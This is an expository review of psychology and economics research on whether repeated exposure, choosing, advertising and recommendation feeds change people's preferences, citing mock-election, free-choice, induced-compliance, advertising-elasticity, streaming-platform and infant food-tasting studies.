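A mock election produced one of the largest exposure effects in recent preregistered work. In *Headlines win elections*, Roland Pfister and colleagues asked online participants to imagine living in a country called Rifaa and to click through 40 pages of its newspaper. Each page had a picture, a headline and arrows showing whether five companies' shares had risen or fallen. Participants could earn 50 cents by picking the best-performing share at the end, which didn't require reading the headlines. Every headline named either Smith or Jones, and one name appeared more often than the other. After choosing a share, participants voted for Smith or Jones as Rifaa's leader. The researchers randomised which name appeared more often and the names' positions on the ballot.

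| Experiment | Tone of the news | Headlines with the frequent name | Voters | Votes for the frequent name (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral to positive | 38 of 40 | 88 | 81.8% (74–90%) |
| 2 | Negative | 38 of 40 | 89 | 41.6% (31–52%) |
| 3 | Balanced | 38 of 40 | 144 | 63.2% (55–71%) |
| 4 | Balanced | 40 of 40 | 143 | 69.2% (62–77%) |

The experiments with balanced news give the best estimate of what repetition does on its own, because with positive news people may also have come to associate the name with pleasant things. Pfister and colleagues concluded that negative news had a weaker influence than positive news, because 41.6% is closer to an even split than 81.8%. But the balanced result in the third experiment is arguably a better baseline than an even split. Compared with that result, positive news added about 19 percentage points and negative news took away about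 22. Repetition may therefore have helped the name even in bad news, with the bad news cancelling the benefit, but the experiments ran separately and the intervals are wide.

In this design, a slight preference can easily produce a vote share as large as 63%. If voters' leanings between the candidates follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, and repetition moves everyone by δ towards the frequent name, that name's share of the vote is Φ(δ/σ), where Φ is the same bell-curve function as before. For a share of 63.2%, δ must be 0.34σ. Participants knew nothing about Smith or Jones, so presumably σ was tiny and a tiny δ was enough. If voters had known the candidates' parties and records, and σ had been ten times as large, the same δ would have given the frequent name 51.3%.

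The ballot format also matters. Participants had to choose between two names and could not abstain, so even a slight preference counted as a full vote. Pfister and colleagues call this a conservative measure, which it is in the sense that a graded scale would be better at detecting small differences.

People also voted straight after the newspaper task, before the effect could fade and without hearing anything else about either candidate. Pfister and colleagues describe a field experiment on Twitter that lacked these advantages. For a month, some users followed a real politician's posts along with two other political accounts, while a control group followed only the other two. The first group came to feel warmer towards the politician, but the researchers found no effect on how people voted in the election.

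It is also doubtful that the Rifaa votes measure liking. A name that appears on nearly every front page probably belongs to somebody important, and voters can reasonably consider that when choosing a leader. In the last two experiments, participants rated the candidate who appeared more often as more active and more assertive, and those who perceived a bigger difference in activity were more likely to vote for that candidate. Some of the effect may therefore be an inference from the news, which people could abandon if they learned more about the candidates.

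### Conditions that strengthen, weaken or remove the effect

Repetition does little for things people already dislike, as Mrkva and Van Boven found with the negative items in their fourth experiment. To explain this, they propose that standing out makes people like an item more and also makes their opinion of it more extreme. Both effects raise the rating of a pleasant item, but they work against each other when the item is unpleasant.

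An unpleasant context can also remove the benefit, as the negative headlines did in Rifaa, but mild unpleasantness does not always remove it. In *Exposure Is Not Enough*, angry faces gained about as much from repetition as happy ones, though both gained less than neutral faces.

Repeated exposure raises liking less when people are already familiar with something. In Van Dessel and colleagues' test with brands, again among people who remembered correctly, going from no showings to two raised liking by 0.19 points, while going from two to twelve added 0.04, which was not significant. Two showings a few seconds apart create very little familiarity, and for products people have known for years, content probably matters far more than repetition. Secară and Opre (2026), in *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News*, tested this kind of product in a preregistered experiment with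 228 people in Romania, most of them students. Participants read 12 articles over two weeks. One group read only favourable articles about dietary supplements, another read only critical ones, a third read a mixture, and a control group read about space.

All three supplement groups read about the topic equally often, but their stated attitudes moved in different directions. Attitudes improved slightly after favourable articles (*d* = 0.30) and fell sharply after critical ones (*d* = 1.02). They also fell in the mixed group (*d* = 0.50), but because of a software error, its members always read a critical article just before each assessment. The critical group ended only 0.32 SD below the control group, a fairer measure of the articles' effect. An indirect test of attitudes showed no significant change. Because the articles contained arguments, the experiment measured repeated persuasion.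 Any benefit of mere exposure was too weak to offset the criticism.

People also have to notice what is being repeated. When De Zilva and colleagues kept some faces out of awareness, repetition had no detectable effect (*d* = 0.06). This conflicts with Monahan and colleagues' results for shapes and characters flashed for 5 milliseconds. The quality of attention may matter too. In *Prior brief meditation reduces distractor inhibition during cognitive interference*, two groups who had briefly meditated preferred faces they had already seen by 0.32 and 0.38 points, while a group who had not meditated showed no preference. The three groups had only 72 participants in total, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

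Spacing out the exposures also helps. Palumbo and colleagues suggest that people expect an item to be easy to take in when they have just seen it, but after a gap the ease is unexpected and they may mistake it for liking. It may also matter whether people judge an item each time they see it. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, a 2026 paper, notes that ratings tend to fall with repetition in studies that ask for a judgement at each showing, and to rise when people only look at first and give their ratings later.

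Distraction seems to keep people from getting bored with repeated music. *Toward a Neural Chronometry for the Aesthetic Experience of Music* describes an experiment by Schellenberg and colleagues in which some people concentrated on the music while others heard it during a distracting task. Liking rose with repetition and then fell among those who concentrated, but it kept rising among those who were distracted. The distracted listeners could still hear the music, so this doesn't contradict the finding that people must notice what is repeated. Van Dessel and colleagues cite an earlier music study by Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner (2004) as evidence that the effect requires awareness.

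### Which conditions a feed meets

Feeds nearly always space out repeated exposures, since they seldom show the same item twice in a row. They also tend to avoid things a user dislikes, but a system that counts angry comments as engagement may keep showing someone a politician she can't stand. Based on the evidence from negative items and headlines, this repetition is unlikely to make her like him more.

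A recommender that relies on past behaviour mostly shows people more of what they already know, which makes the novelty condition harder to meet. The exceptions are new artists, new brands and obscure candidates in local elections. Pfister and colleagues think their results apply best to such elections, where voters know little about any candidate and often have no party label to guide them.

Attention varies with the kind of feed. People scrolling through posts may barely register most of them, and are unlikely to rehearse anything except the catchiest slogans. They also judge posts as they go, by liking, skipping or scrolling on, which resembles the studies in which ratings fell. A music service playing in the background comes much closer to the favourable conditions. If it repeats a few unfamiliar techno tracks across a long playlist while our listener is cooking, the repeats are well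 spaced, she only half hears them, and she has no particular reason to dislike them.

Few of the recent preregistered studies repeat Zajonc's design, and some test related effects of repetition instead. *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* (Orchinik, Bhui and Rand, 2025) replicated a finding that people condemn a false news story less harshly after encountering it repeatedly. That is a change in moral judgement, and people could become more tolerant of a story without liking it any better.

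## Experiments on whether choosing changes what people like

In most exposure experiments, people mostly just look at what the experimenter shows them. On a platform, they also choose which titles to click, which tracks to skip and which accounts to follow. Since the 1950s, psychologists have argued that choosing something makes people like it more and that rejecting something makes them like it less, an effect called choice-induced preference change. If they are right, a recommender may not need forty repetitions to influence someone's taste. A striking thumbnail could prompt the first click, and the click itself would make the user like the item slightly more, which could lead to more clicks and recommendations.

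### Rate, choose, rate again

The psychologist Jack Brehm published the first experiment of this kind in 1956, using household objects. In his method, the free-choice paradigm, participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Later experimenters used items ranging from music albums to jobs, and typically found that the chosen item's rating rose and the rejected item's fell. They measure the combined shift as the spreading of alternatives:

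spread = (change in the chosen item's rating) − (change in the rejected item's rating)

If a listener rates two albums 7, chooses one, and then rates them 7.5 and 6.8, the spread is 0.5 − (−0.2) = 0.7.

The best-known explanation is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. Someone who chooses between two equally attractive things has to give up the good points of one and accept the bad points of the other. Festinger thought this was uncomfortable, and that people ease the discomfort by deciding the chosen thing was better all along. His theory predicts that people's ratings of the two things will move further apart after a hard choice than after an easy one, and experimenters usually found that.

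Daryl Bem proposed instead that people work out what they like partly by observing their own behaviour, much as they would work out what a stranger likes. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who remembers buying a shampoo and concludes she must like it, having forgotten that it was on promotion. A listener could make the same mistake about a track she clicked only because it was at the top of the screen.

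### A spread without a change in taste

In 2010, the economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen argued that Brehm's method can produce a spread even when nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imprecise, so a participant who gives two items the same rating seldom likes them equally, and her choice reveals which one she prefers. The table shows an example.

| Item | True value | First rating | Choice | Second rating |
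|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | chosen | 8 |
| B | 6 | 7 | rejected | 6 |

Her first ratings were each off by one point, and her second ratings were accurate. Her rating of A rose by 1 and her rating of B fell by 1, so the spread is 2, even though how much she liked each one did not change.

Such errors don't cancel out, because the participant decides which item is labelled "chosen" and she mostly chooses what she prefers. Positive spreads therefore outnumber negative ones. If the experimenter tossed a coin to assign the label instead, half of all pairs like this one would show a spread of 2 and half a spread of −2.

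The bias can be large. Suppose a listener's true values for a set of albums follow a bell curve with an SD of 2 points, and her ratings contain random error with an SD of 1. If she first gives two albums the same rating, the true value of each has a variance of (2² × 1²)/(2² + 1²) = 0.8 around its expected level. The gap between the two true values has an SD of √1.6, or 1.26, and an average size of 1.26 × √(2/π), or about 1.0. The expected spread is therefore about 1 point if she always chooses the album she truly prefers, or about 0.7 if her choices are as error-prone as her ratings.

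Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, showed the same thing by simulation. They simulated an experiment 10,000 times, each time with ten artificial participants whose preferences never changed, and still found a clear spread. The false effect also matched the predictions of dissonance theory. Hard choices produced a spread, while easy ones produced almost none. When both items were attractive, most of the spread came from a fall in the rejected item's rating, and when both were unattractive, most came from a rise in the chosen item's. Psychologists had seen these patterns in real data and taken them as support for the theory, but they would appear even without dissonance.

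Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that the spread must be positive whenever ratings and choices both reflect fixed preferences with some error. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found that the proof was wrong. They built a model that met all of its assumptions but could give a spread of zero or less. This can happen when the first ratings differ. Suppose someone rates A at 9 and B at 5, although the true values are again 8 and 6. She chooses A and then rates them 8 and 6. The gap has shrunk from 4 points to 2, a spread of −2, because her first ratings were too far apart.

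Alós-Ferrer and Shi concluded that the method is flawed but that decades of positive results probably reflect something real, since the bias need not be positive. That seems too generous to the older experiments, because Alós-Ferrer and Shi also proved that the bias is always positive when the two first ratings are identical, and experimenters studying hard choices deliberately pair items with identical or very similar ratings.

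### Removing the bias

One solution is to measure the bias and subtract it. In a rate-rate-choose control group, participants rate everything twice before choosing. Their choice can't have affected the ratings, so any spread in this group must be an artefact. If the usual order gives a spread of 1.0 and the control order gives 0.7, choosing accounts for 0.3. When Chen and Risen tried this, they found no difference between the two orders. They then made the choice more important to participants and found a difference that just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

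Another solution is to make people choose blindly. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan, 2010), 21 people rated 80 holiday destinations from 1 to 6 by how happy they would be to go there. The researchers then told them that the names of two destinations would flash on the screen too briefly to read, and asked them to pick one anyway. The screen actually flashed only strings of symbols. After each button press, it showed two destinations and marked one as the participant's choice. Participants therefore could not have chosen according to their existing preferences.

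Participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen, while their ratings of the rejected ones did not change. In two further groups, totalling 39 people, a computer openly made each choice and participants pressed a button to show which option it had picked. Their ratings did not change significantly. But the blind-choice result is fragile because the difference between chosen and rejected destinations fell short of the usual threshold for significance. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Current Decisions Shape Your Future Preferences*, Sharot said the effect was much smaller than with ordinary choices, as one would expect if much of the ordinary effect is an artefact.

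The implicit-choice design only partly solves the problem. Instead of choosing between two equally rated items, participants reject one in favor of a better item and choose the other over a worse item. Izuma and Murayama pointed out that the researchers who used this design dropped the cases in which participants chose unexpectedly, which let some of the bias back in. The researchers also ran a check that kept every case and still found an effect.

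Izuma and Murayama pooled four results from experiments with adequate controls and found an average effect of *d* = 0.26 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.42). An earlier meta-analysis of uncorrected experiments had estimated the effect at 0.61. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, later pooled 43 corrected experiments with 2,191 participants and found *d* = 0.40 (interval 0.32 to 0.49). They reached this result with several methods of analysis and found no sign of publication bias.

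This is the best available estimate, and it suggests that choosing changes liking by about two-thirds as much as the uncorrected experiments implied. It may still be somewhat too high. The 43 studies averaged only 51 participants each, and many tests for publication bias rely on smaller studies showing larger effects, so they can miss the bias when nearly all the studies are small.

### A test with real money

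The economists Alós-Ferrer and Granic had other doubts about this research. Participants usually made hypothetical choices between vaguely described options, and experimenters often deceived them. So the two designed an experiment with real payments and no deception, and a journal reviewed their plan before they collected any data.

Participants chose between lotteries, such as one that offered a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise paid £1.50. They first compared each of eight target lotteries with an altered version of it, for example one with a slightly higher or lower chance of the larger prize. The target was always the better option for one randomly assigned group, so anyone paying attention would choose it, and always the worse option for the other group, so they would reject it. Everyone then chose between the same eight targets and eight new lotteries, such as a 38% chance of £3.70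 and otherwise £1.70, where neither lottery was clearly better. One of each participant's sixteen choices, picked at random, determined a real payment.

Choosing a lottery in the first round had no detectable effect on how often people picked it in the second. Among the 586 people who had always picked the better lottery in the first round, those who had chosen the target lotteries picked them again 6.05 times out of 8 on average, while those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times. Earlier choice increased the chance of picking a target by an estimated 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7, so an increase of more than about 4 points is unlikely. A separate group that had never seen the targets picked them 6.06 times, so earlier exposure had no detectable effect either.

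The result is strong evidence against the idea that any choice automatically makes the chosen thing more attractive, but weaker evidence against the theories of Festinger and Bem. Turning down an obviously worse lottery involves no sacrifice, so it should cause no dissonance. People also learn nothing about their own tastes from it, since everybody prefers more money. Alós-Ferrer and Granic accept that the effect may require a trade-off, but argue that psychologists had described it as happening without one.

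Lotteries also require little imagination, because the odds and prizes are on the screen. Someone rating "Greece" or "Thailand" has to picture a holiday there, and could easily picture a slightly better one after choosing it. Choosing may therefore affect liking mainly when people are unsure how good something is. A thumbnail and a title are closer to the name of a holiday destination than to a lottery, so the null result does not rule out an effect of clicking, but it suggests the effect would be small for things a user knows well or when one option is plainly better than the rest.

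### The essay experiment in 39 laboratories

A second large test used a different method, induced compliance, in which people argue for something they oppose. According to dissonance theory, their opinions should move toward the position they argued for if they felt free to refuse. If they had no choice, they can blame the experimenter and keep their opinion.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most of the laboratories, two groups of students wrote arguments for raising their own university's tuition fees. One group was simply told to start. The other was told that taking part was completely voluntary, and these students agreed aloud and signed a form. A third group wrote about other university policies. All three groups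 then rated their support for the fee increase on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Group | Average support for the policy |
|---|---|
| Argued for it, reminded that they could refuse | 2.60 |
| Argued for it, simply told to start | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies | 2.14 |

Reminding students that they could refuse to argue for the policy made no difference to their support for it (*d* = −0.03, with an interval of −0.10 to 0.04). Vaidis and colleagues had based their design on a 1983 experiment with 30 participants that found *d* = 2.40. Students who argued for the policy did support it more than students who wrote about something else (*d* = 0.26). Vaidis and colleagues say this might be because the students' arguments conflicted with their opinions, but the students may also have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments.

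In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied to critics who disputed the failure to replicate. One objection was that the students who were simply told to start had rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 out of 9, near the middle of the scale. They may therefore have felt free enough to experience dissonance, leaving too little contrast between the groups. Sleegers and colleagues answered that nine earlier experiments had been presented as support for the theory despite even higher ratings in the equivalent group.

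Other critics reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer had changed their attitudes more. Sleegers and colleagues pointed out that this is only a correlation. Students who felt strongly about fees may have been harder to persuade and less comfortable refusing to argue against their own view.

The older evidence is too weak to settle the dispute in the theory's favour. Sleegers and colleagues surveyed about a hundred earlier experiments and found that none were preregistered and that the median was 13.5 participants per condition. With groups that small, a difference is significant only if the observed *d* is about 0.8 or more. An earlier meta-analysis of this method found an average effect of 0.81, as one might expect if researchers mostly published significant results.

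Nobody in the essay experiment chose between two options, so its result does not contradict Enisman and colleagues' estimate. Sleegers and colleagues say that failing to replicate one method does not disprove dissonance theory. But the failed replication does weaken the case that dissonance explains choice effects, and it shows that a psychological effect supported by dozens of small experiments can still fail a large test. No preregistered test of comparable size has yet used the free-choice method with difficult choices between everyday things.

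### Whether the shift comes before the choice

Festinger and Bem both assumed that people choose first and change their ratings afterwards. In *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, Lee and Holyoak (2023) tested this by asking people to rate two snacks while they were still choosing between them. All 178 participants rated 100 snacks on a 100-point scale, made 50 choices between pairs, and rated the snacks again. During the choices, one group only clicked on the snack they preferred, another rated both snacks and then clicked, and a third only rated them, with the higher rating counting as the choice.

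| Group | Spread during the choice | Spread in the final ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked only | not measured | 2.1 |
| Rated, then clicked | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Rated only | 6.5 | 2.2 |

Ratings had moved apart before people reported a choice. Larger shifts at that stage went with faster, more confident choices. Lee and Holyoak therefore argue that people refine their estimates as they deliberate, and that this helps them decide.

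On this account, some apparent changes in taste are closer to learning. Someone who hasn't thought much about two snacks gives them rough ratings, and choosing between them makes her consider them more carefully. A recommender that prompted her to choose would then be helping her discover her taste, and might also be changing it.

The raw figures also show the size of the effect more clearly than *d* does. The spread in the final ratings was about 2 points out of 100. A shift of that size can reverse a later choice only if the rejected snack was previously ahead by less than that.

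### How long the shift lasts

By the final ratings, about half of the spread during the choice had disappeared in the group that rated and then clicked, and about two-thirds had disappeared in the group that only rated. The session took about 45 minutes. Lee and Holyoak suggest that people exaggerate the difference between two options to make deciding easier, and that the exaggeration fades after they decide.

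Some of that fading may come from rating error. In the group that only rated, the "chosen" snack was whichever one was rated higher at that moment, so an accidental overestimate added to the spread and then disappeared at the next rating. This could explain why that group showed the largest spread during the choice but ended up level with the others. Lee and Holyoak used simulations to rule out random error as the sole cause of the spread, but it may still have inflated the later drop.

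The best evidence that some of the shift lasts for days comes from an experiment with smells. In *When Flexibility Is Stable*, Coppin, Delplanque and colleagues (2012) had 41 students in Geneva sniff eight odours from felt-tip pens, rate them, choose between pairs and rate them again. A week later, the students still rated the odours they had chosen in difficult choices as more pleasant than they had at first, and the ones they had rejected as less pleasant. This was true even when they had forgotten which odour they chose, so they were not simply trying to appear consistent.

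However, forgetting does not rule out Chen and Risen's artefact. People in a rate-rate-choose group also show a spread, even though they have not yet made a choice when they give their second rating. The researchers therefore ran another experiment, in which people chose between odours before smelling them, so their choices could not reflect how much they liked the smells. *When Flexibility Is Stable* reports that choosing still affected the ratings and that the effect lasted.

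Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, tested whether the effect of choosing lasts for years. They analysed data from 39 students who rated holiday destinations. Then 19 of the students chose between pairs of destinations, while the other 20 watched a computer choose at random. All of them rated the destinations again a few minutes later, and those who could be reached did so once more 2.5 to 3 years after that. Students who had made their own choices gave higher ratings to the destinations they had picked in difficult choices, both minutes and years later. The computer's choices had no detectable effect at either point.

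Only 18 of the 39 students returned for the later ratings, nine from each group. The artefact is also a serious problem here because it does not fade. If a student slightly preferred Greece to Thailand all along, her choice would reveal that preference, and her ratings could still reflect it three years later. To estimate the artefact, Sharot and colleagues asked the returning students in the computer group to make their own choices at the end. Among students who had chosen at the start, the immediate rise in ratings was larger than this control could explain. But Izuma and Murayama noted that the paper reported no significant difference between the groups for the later ratings, which are the ones that test whether the change lasted. They also objected that choices made three years apart may contain different amounts of error.

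After three years, students' ratings of the destinations they had picked in easy choices had fallen, and their ratings of those they had rejected had risen. Sharot and colleagues had not predicted this and advised caution. One would expect this result if some of the first ratings had been too extreme, as in the example with ratings of 9 and 5.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed. In a choice-blindness experiment, researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for the one she rejected, and many people do not notice. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports such an experiment with faces in Singapore, which found no differences in attractiveness ratings two weeks later. Coppin and colleagues describe older work in which people liked an art print more 11 days after choosing it if they could not change their minds, but became less satisfied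 with a small gift six to eight weeks after choosing it. In another study, graduates' opinion of the organisation they had chosen to work for fell during their first year there and stayed low for at least two more years.

Experience may explain some of this disagreement. The graduates learned what their employers were really like, which erased any enthusiasm they had gained by choosing. Sharot's students probably never visited most of the destinations they rated, so little happened to correct an inflated opinion. A platform user is more like the graduates, because she usually watches or hears her choice immediately. If she clicks on a techno track and finds it dull, the dullness should affect her rating far more than the point or two added by having chosen it.

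### Autoplay and clicking

A listener using autoplay is in much the same position as Sharot's participants when they watched the computer choose. On that evidence, autoplay should influence her only through exposure and what she learns from listening. If she picks the same track from a list, her choice could also make her like it a little more. A click is therefore more likely than an automatic play to strengthen a taste, even though a platform may count each as one play.

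The evidence for this distinction comes mostly from small groups. In Sharot's blind-choice paper, groups of 19 and 20 people watched the computer choose, too few to rule out a small effect. But the researchers also compared all three groups and found that the effect of choice on ratings depended on whether people believed they had made the choice themselves (*p* < 0.01).

Believing they had chosen was enough to change what people liked, since the blind choosers had no real control over the outcome. An app might produce a similar effect by presenting its own selection as the listener's, for instance by calling an automatic playlist "your picks". That is a guess, because the participants had at least pressed a button and thought they were choosing.

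A track that starts automatically and that the listener doesn't skip is harder to classify. She could have stopped it, so she might think of letting it play as a choice. The essay experiment suggests that this kind of freedom has little effect, since students who had just heard that they could refuse changed their attitudes no more than those who received an instruction. But both groups were actively writing arguments for higher fees, which is very different from listening to music.

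People can also come to value things they never chose. The choice-blindness paper mentions the endowment effect, in which people who receive an object at random ask more to sell it than others will pay for it. A listener might similarly value an album more after an app adds it to her library without asking, if she thinks of the library as her own.

Clicks probably differ in their effects too. A recommender tends to fill the top of the screen with items it predicts the user will like about equally, so many of her choices will be close, and close choices are the ones that shifted ratings in the laboratory. Searching for a favourite song and clicking on it is more like choosing the better lottery, and probably doesn't change how much she likes the song.

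The effect of repeated choices is harder to predict. In both Sharot's blind-choice experiment and Lee and Holyoak's, each item appeared in only one pair, so the results show the effect of a single choice. If people infer their tastes from their behaviour, as Bem thought, every click on techno gives a listener another reason to believe she likes it. If choosing mainly helps people refine uncertain estimates of how much they like something, the first few clicks should matter most, because by the tenth she already knows what she thinks of the music.

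## Field evidence from advertising, food and music

In most laboratory experiments, a repeated item competes with only a few equally unfamiliar ones. Outside the laboratory, people already have favourites, ignore much of what they see and encounter rival products just as often. Companies have repeated messages under these conditions for decades and can check sales afterwards.

*Advertising Repetition* (Schmidt and Eisend, 2015) pooled experiments that varied how many times people saw an advertisement. Attitudes were most favourable after about ten exposures, while recall rose linearly and did not level off before the eighth. Attitudes peaked much sooner than liking for laboratory images, which peaked at about 60 exposures, perhaps because people tire quickly of a sales pitch. But the researchers controlled what people saw, so the results are a better guide to advertisements that people notice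 than to those they ignore.

### What an advertising elasticity measures

Economists usually measure the effect of advertising on sales as an elasticity, the percentage change in sales that a 1% increase in advertising produces. Suppose a cereal brand sells a million boxes a year and advertises 10% more. If the elasticity is 0.02, sales rise by 0.2%, or 2,000 boxes.

In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) estimated how television advertising affected sales of 288 brands, mostly established ones, using advertising data and sales from 12,671 American stores between 2010 and 2014. The average elasticity of sales with respect to advertising was 0.023, and the median was 0.014. For two-thirds of the brands, they could not distinguish the effect from zero.

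Brands advertise most where and when they expect to sell most, so a raw comparison exaggerates the effect of advertising. Shapiro and colleagues therefore adjusted for seasonal patterns, national trends and lasting differences between stores. The remaining variation in advertising depended largely on which slots happened to be available. Without these adjustments, the median elasticity was 0.030, about twice the adjusted figure. The low estimates don't seem to be due to a lack of data either, because they moved closer to zero when the researchers kept only the brands they could measure more precisely.

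These are long-run elasticities, so they include later sales as well as immediate ones. Shapiro and colleagues assumed that each week's advertising keeps 90% of its strength from one week to the next, which leaves half after between six and seven weeks. When they instead estimated this rate for each brand, the median elasticity was 0.009. Their results are good evidence that the total effect is small, but weak evidence about how long it lasts, because the main model assumes the rate of decay.

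Earlier reviews had found much larger effects. Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025), in *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, suspected publication bias and tested for it with 538 elasticities from 40 studies. The simple averages were 0.09 in the short term and 0.14 in the long term, similar to those in the earlier reviews. But the less precise estimates tended to be larger, which is a common sign of publication bias.

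To correct for this, they fitted a line:

reported elasticity = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (standard error of the estimate)

The corrected elasticity is *b*₀, the value the line predicts for a perfectly precise study. For short-term effects, *b*₀ was 0.0008 and *b*₁ was 1.90, so a study with a standard error of 0.04 would typically report an elasticity of about 0.077, almost a hundred times the corrected value. The corrected long-term elasticity, based on only 42 estimates, was 0.03. Neither corrected elasticity differed significantly from zero.

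The table shows how much sales would rise if a brand doubled its advertising and the elasticity stayed constant. For an elasticity of *e*, the increase is 2^*e* − 1. The cable experiments, described by Shapiro and colleagues, randomly assigned advertising to households in the 1980s.

| Evidence | Elasticity | Extra sales from doubling advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier meta-analyses, long-term | above 0.15 | above 11% |
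| Cable television experiments, established products | 0.05 | 3.5% |
| Korkames and colleagues, long-term | 0.03 | 2.1% |
| Shapiro and colleagues, average brand | 0.023 | 1.6% |
| Shapiro and colleagues, median brand | 0.014 | 1.0% |
| Korkames and colleagues, short-term | 0.0008 | 0.06% |

These numbers conflict less with the laboratory results than they might seem to. Most shoppers have already seen a big brand's advertisements many times. On Zajonc's logarithmic curve, a few more exposures would add little, and most of the effect on liking could have happened years before the data began. Korkames and colleagues note that earlier meta-analyses found higher elasticities for new products, which is consistent with this explanation.

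Sales are also an imperfect measure of preference. An advertisement can sell more cereal without changing anyone's taste, or make people like a brand slightly more without changing what they buy.

Recommenders may have more influence than the average television advertisement. Korkames and colleagues found the highest elasticities for internet advertising, and they estimate that elasticities approach 0.10 in highly favourable conditions. Even at that elasticity, doubling advertising would raise sales by only about 7%.

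### While exposure continues, and after it stops

Most field experiments are too short to show whether effects build up. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an exception, which ran on the American music service Pandora from 2014 to 2016. For 21 months, the researchers randomly varied how many advertisements interrupted the music for almost 35 million listeners. The group with the most advertisements heard about 5.0 an hour and the group with the fewest heard 2.7.

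By the final month, each extra advertisement per hour had reduced listening time by 2.1%. One extra advertisement raised the usual load by about 28%, so the elasticity of listening with respect to advertising was roughly −0.07, compared with about −0.02 in the first month. The effect grew until it mostly levelled off after 12 to 15 months. About a fifth of the fall in listening came from shorter sessions, and the rest came from people using the app on fewer days or leaving altogether.

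The experiment measured how people responded to interruptions, not whether they came to like the brands. Advertisers also capped how often one person heard the same advertisement. Still, if listeners had simply got used to the interruptions, the groups should have become more alike over time, but they grew further apart. Listeners may have become more annoyed by the advertisements, but Goli and colleagues suggest two other explanations: people take time to notice a change in advertising, and listening less weakens the habit.

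Slow responses seem to be common on large platforms. In a second Pandora experiment, with over seven million users, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) found that the effect on listening once again took more than a year to stabilise. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry experiments, describes a YouTube test in which more diverse home-page recommendations increased the number of users who watched at least one video a day, an effect that grew over more than four months. *Breaking the Loop* (2026) tested each version of YouTube Music's recommendations for only two weeks, and warns that this is too short to show whether people's repertoires grow.

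Short experiments can therefore miss effects that build up slowly. But an effect that grows during exposure may still depend on continued exposure. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), a field experiment at Spotify, personalised podcast recommendations had large effects on listening during the experiment. The effects shrank quickly once it ended, and some disappeared. The researchers concluded that a short period of personalised recommendations had not changed what users later sought out for themselves.

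This is what one would expect if the recommendations had mainly changed which podcasts users were shown rather than what they liked. The comparison is imperfect because Spotify briefly removed the podcast shelf after the experiment, then extended podcast promotion to all users in early June 2019. Even so, a lasting difference in taste could have shown up in what people searched for, and it did not.

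### Campaign advertising

Political advertising can also have large effects that fade quickly. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, ran an experiment with Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign. They randomized the start date and volume of his television advertisements in each media market. The campaign spent about $2 million on television and radio advertising, while pollsters interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day.

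Support for Perry rose strongly where the advertisements ran, but most of the gain disappeared within a week or two. Gerber and colleagues thought this pattern was consistent with priming, in which an advertisement temporarily brings certain thoughts about a candidate to mind. It fits less well with the idea that voters keep a running tally of their impressions, because the gain would then have lasted after the advertising stopped.

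A much longer campaign had small effects on turnout. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) studied an $8.9 million programme that sent voters social media advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden during the 2020 presidential election. It ran for eight months in five closely contested states. The 2 million participants, including a control group that was not sent the advertisements, were voters whom the campaign considered persuadable and who followed politics little.

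The advertisements did not detectably change average turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference between the two groups was only just significant (*p* = 0.036).

Ballots are secret, so the experiment could not show whether anyone switched candidates. Opinions may have changed somewhat more than turnout did, because people can change their minds about a candidate without becoming more or less likely to vote. But a small change in turnout is hard to reconcile with the idea that months of repetition transformed how people felt about the candidates. Unlike the participants in the Rifaa mock election, American voters in 2020 already knew a good deal about Trump and Biden and constantly heard about both from other sources.

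### Repeated tasting

Food provides the best field evidence that repetition can change a preference for months. In *Effects of repeated exposure on acceptance of initially disliked vegetables in 7-month old infants*, Maier, Chabanet and colleagues (2007) asked 49 mothers to choose a vegetable purée that their baby disliked. The mothers offered it eight times, every other day, and served a purée the baby liked on the days in between.

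At first, the babies ate an average of 39 grams of the disliked purée. By the eighth serving they ate 174 grams, almost as much as the 186 grams they ate of the purée they had liked from the start. Nine months later, according to their mothers, 63% of the children were still eating and liking the vegetable they had initially disliked.

The study had no separate control group, so some of the change could reflect babies eating more as they grow. But growth can explain only a little of it, because intake of the liked purée, about 164 grams at the beginning, rose far less over the same fortnight. The nine-month result is less certain, because some children would have come to accept the vegetable anyway.

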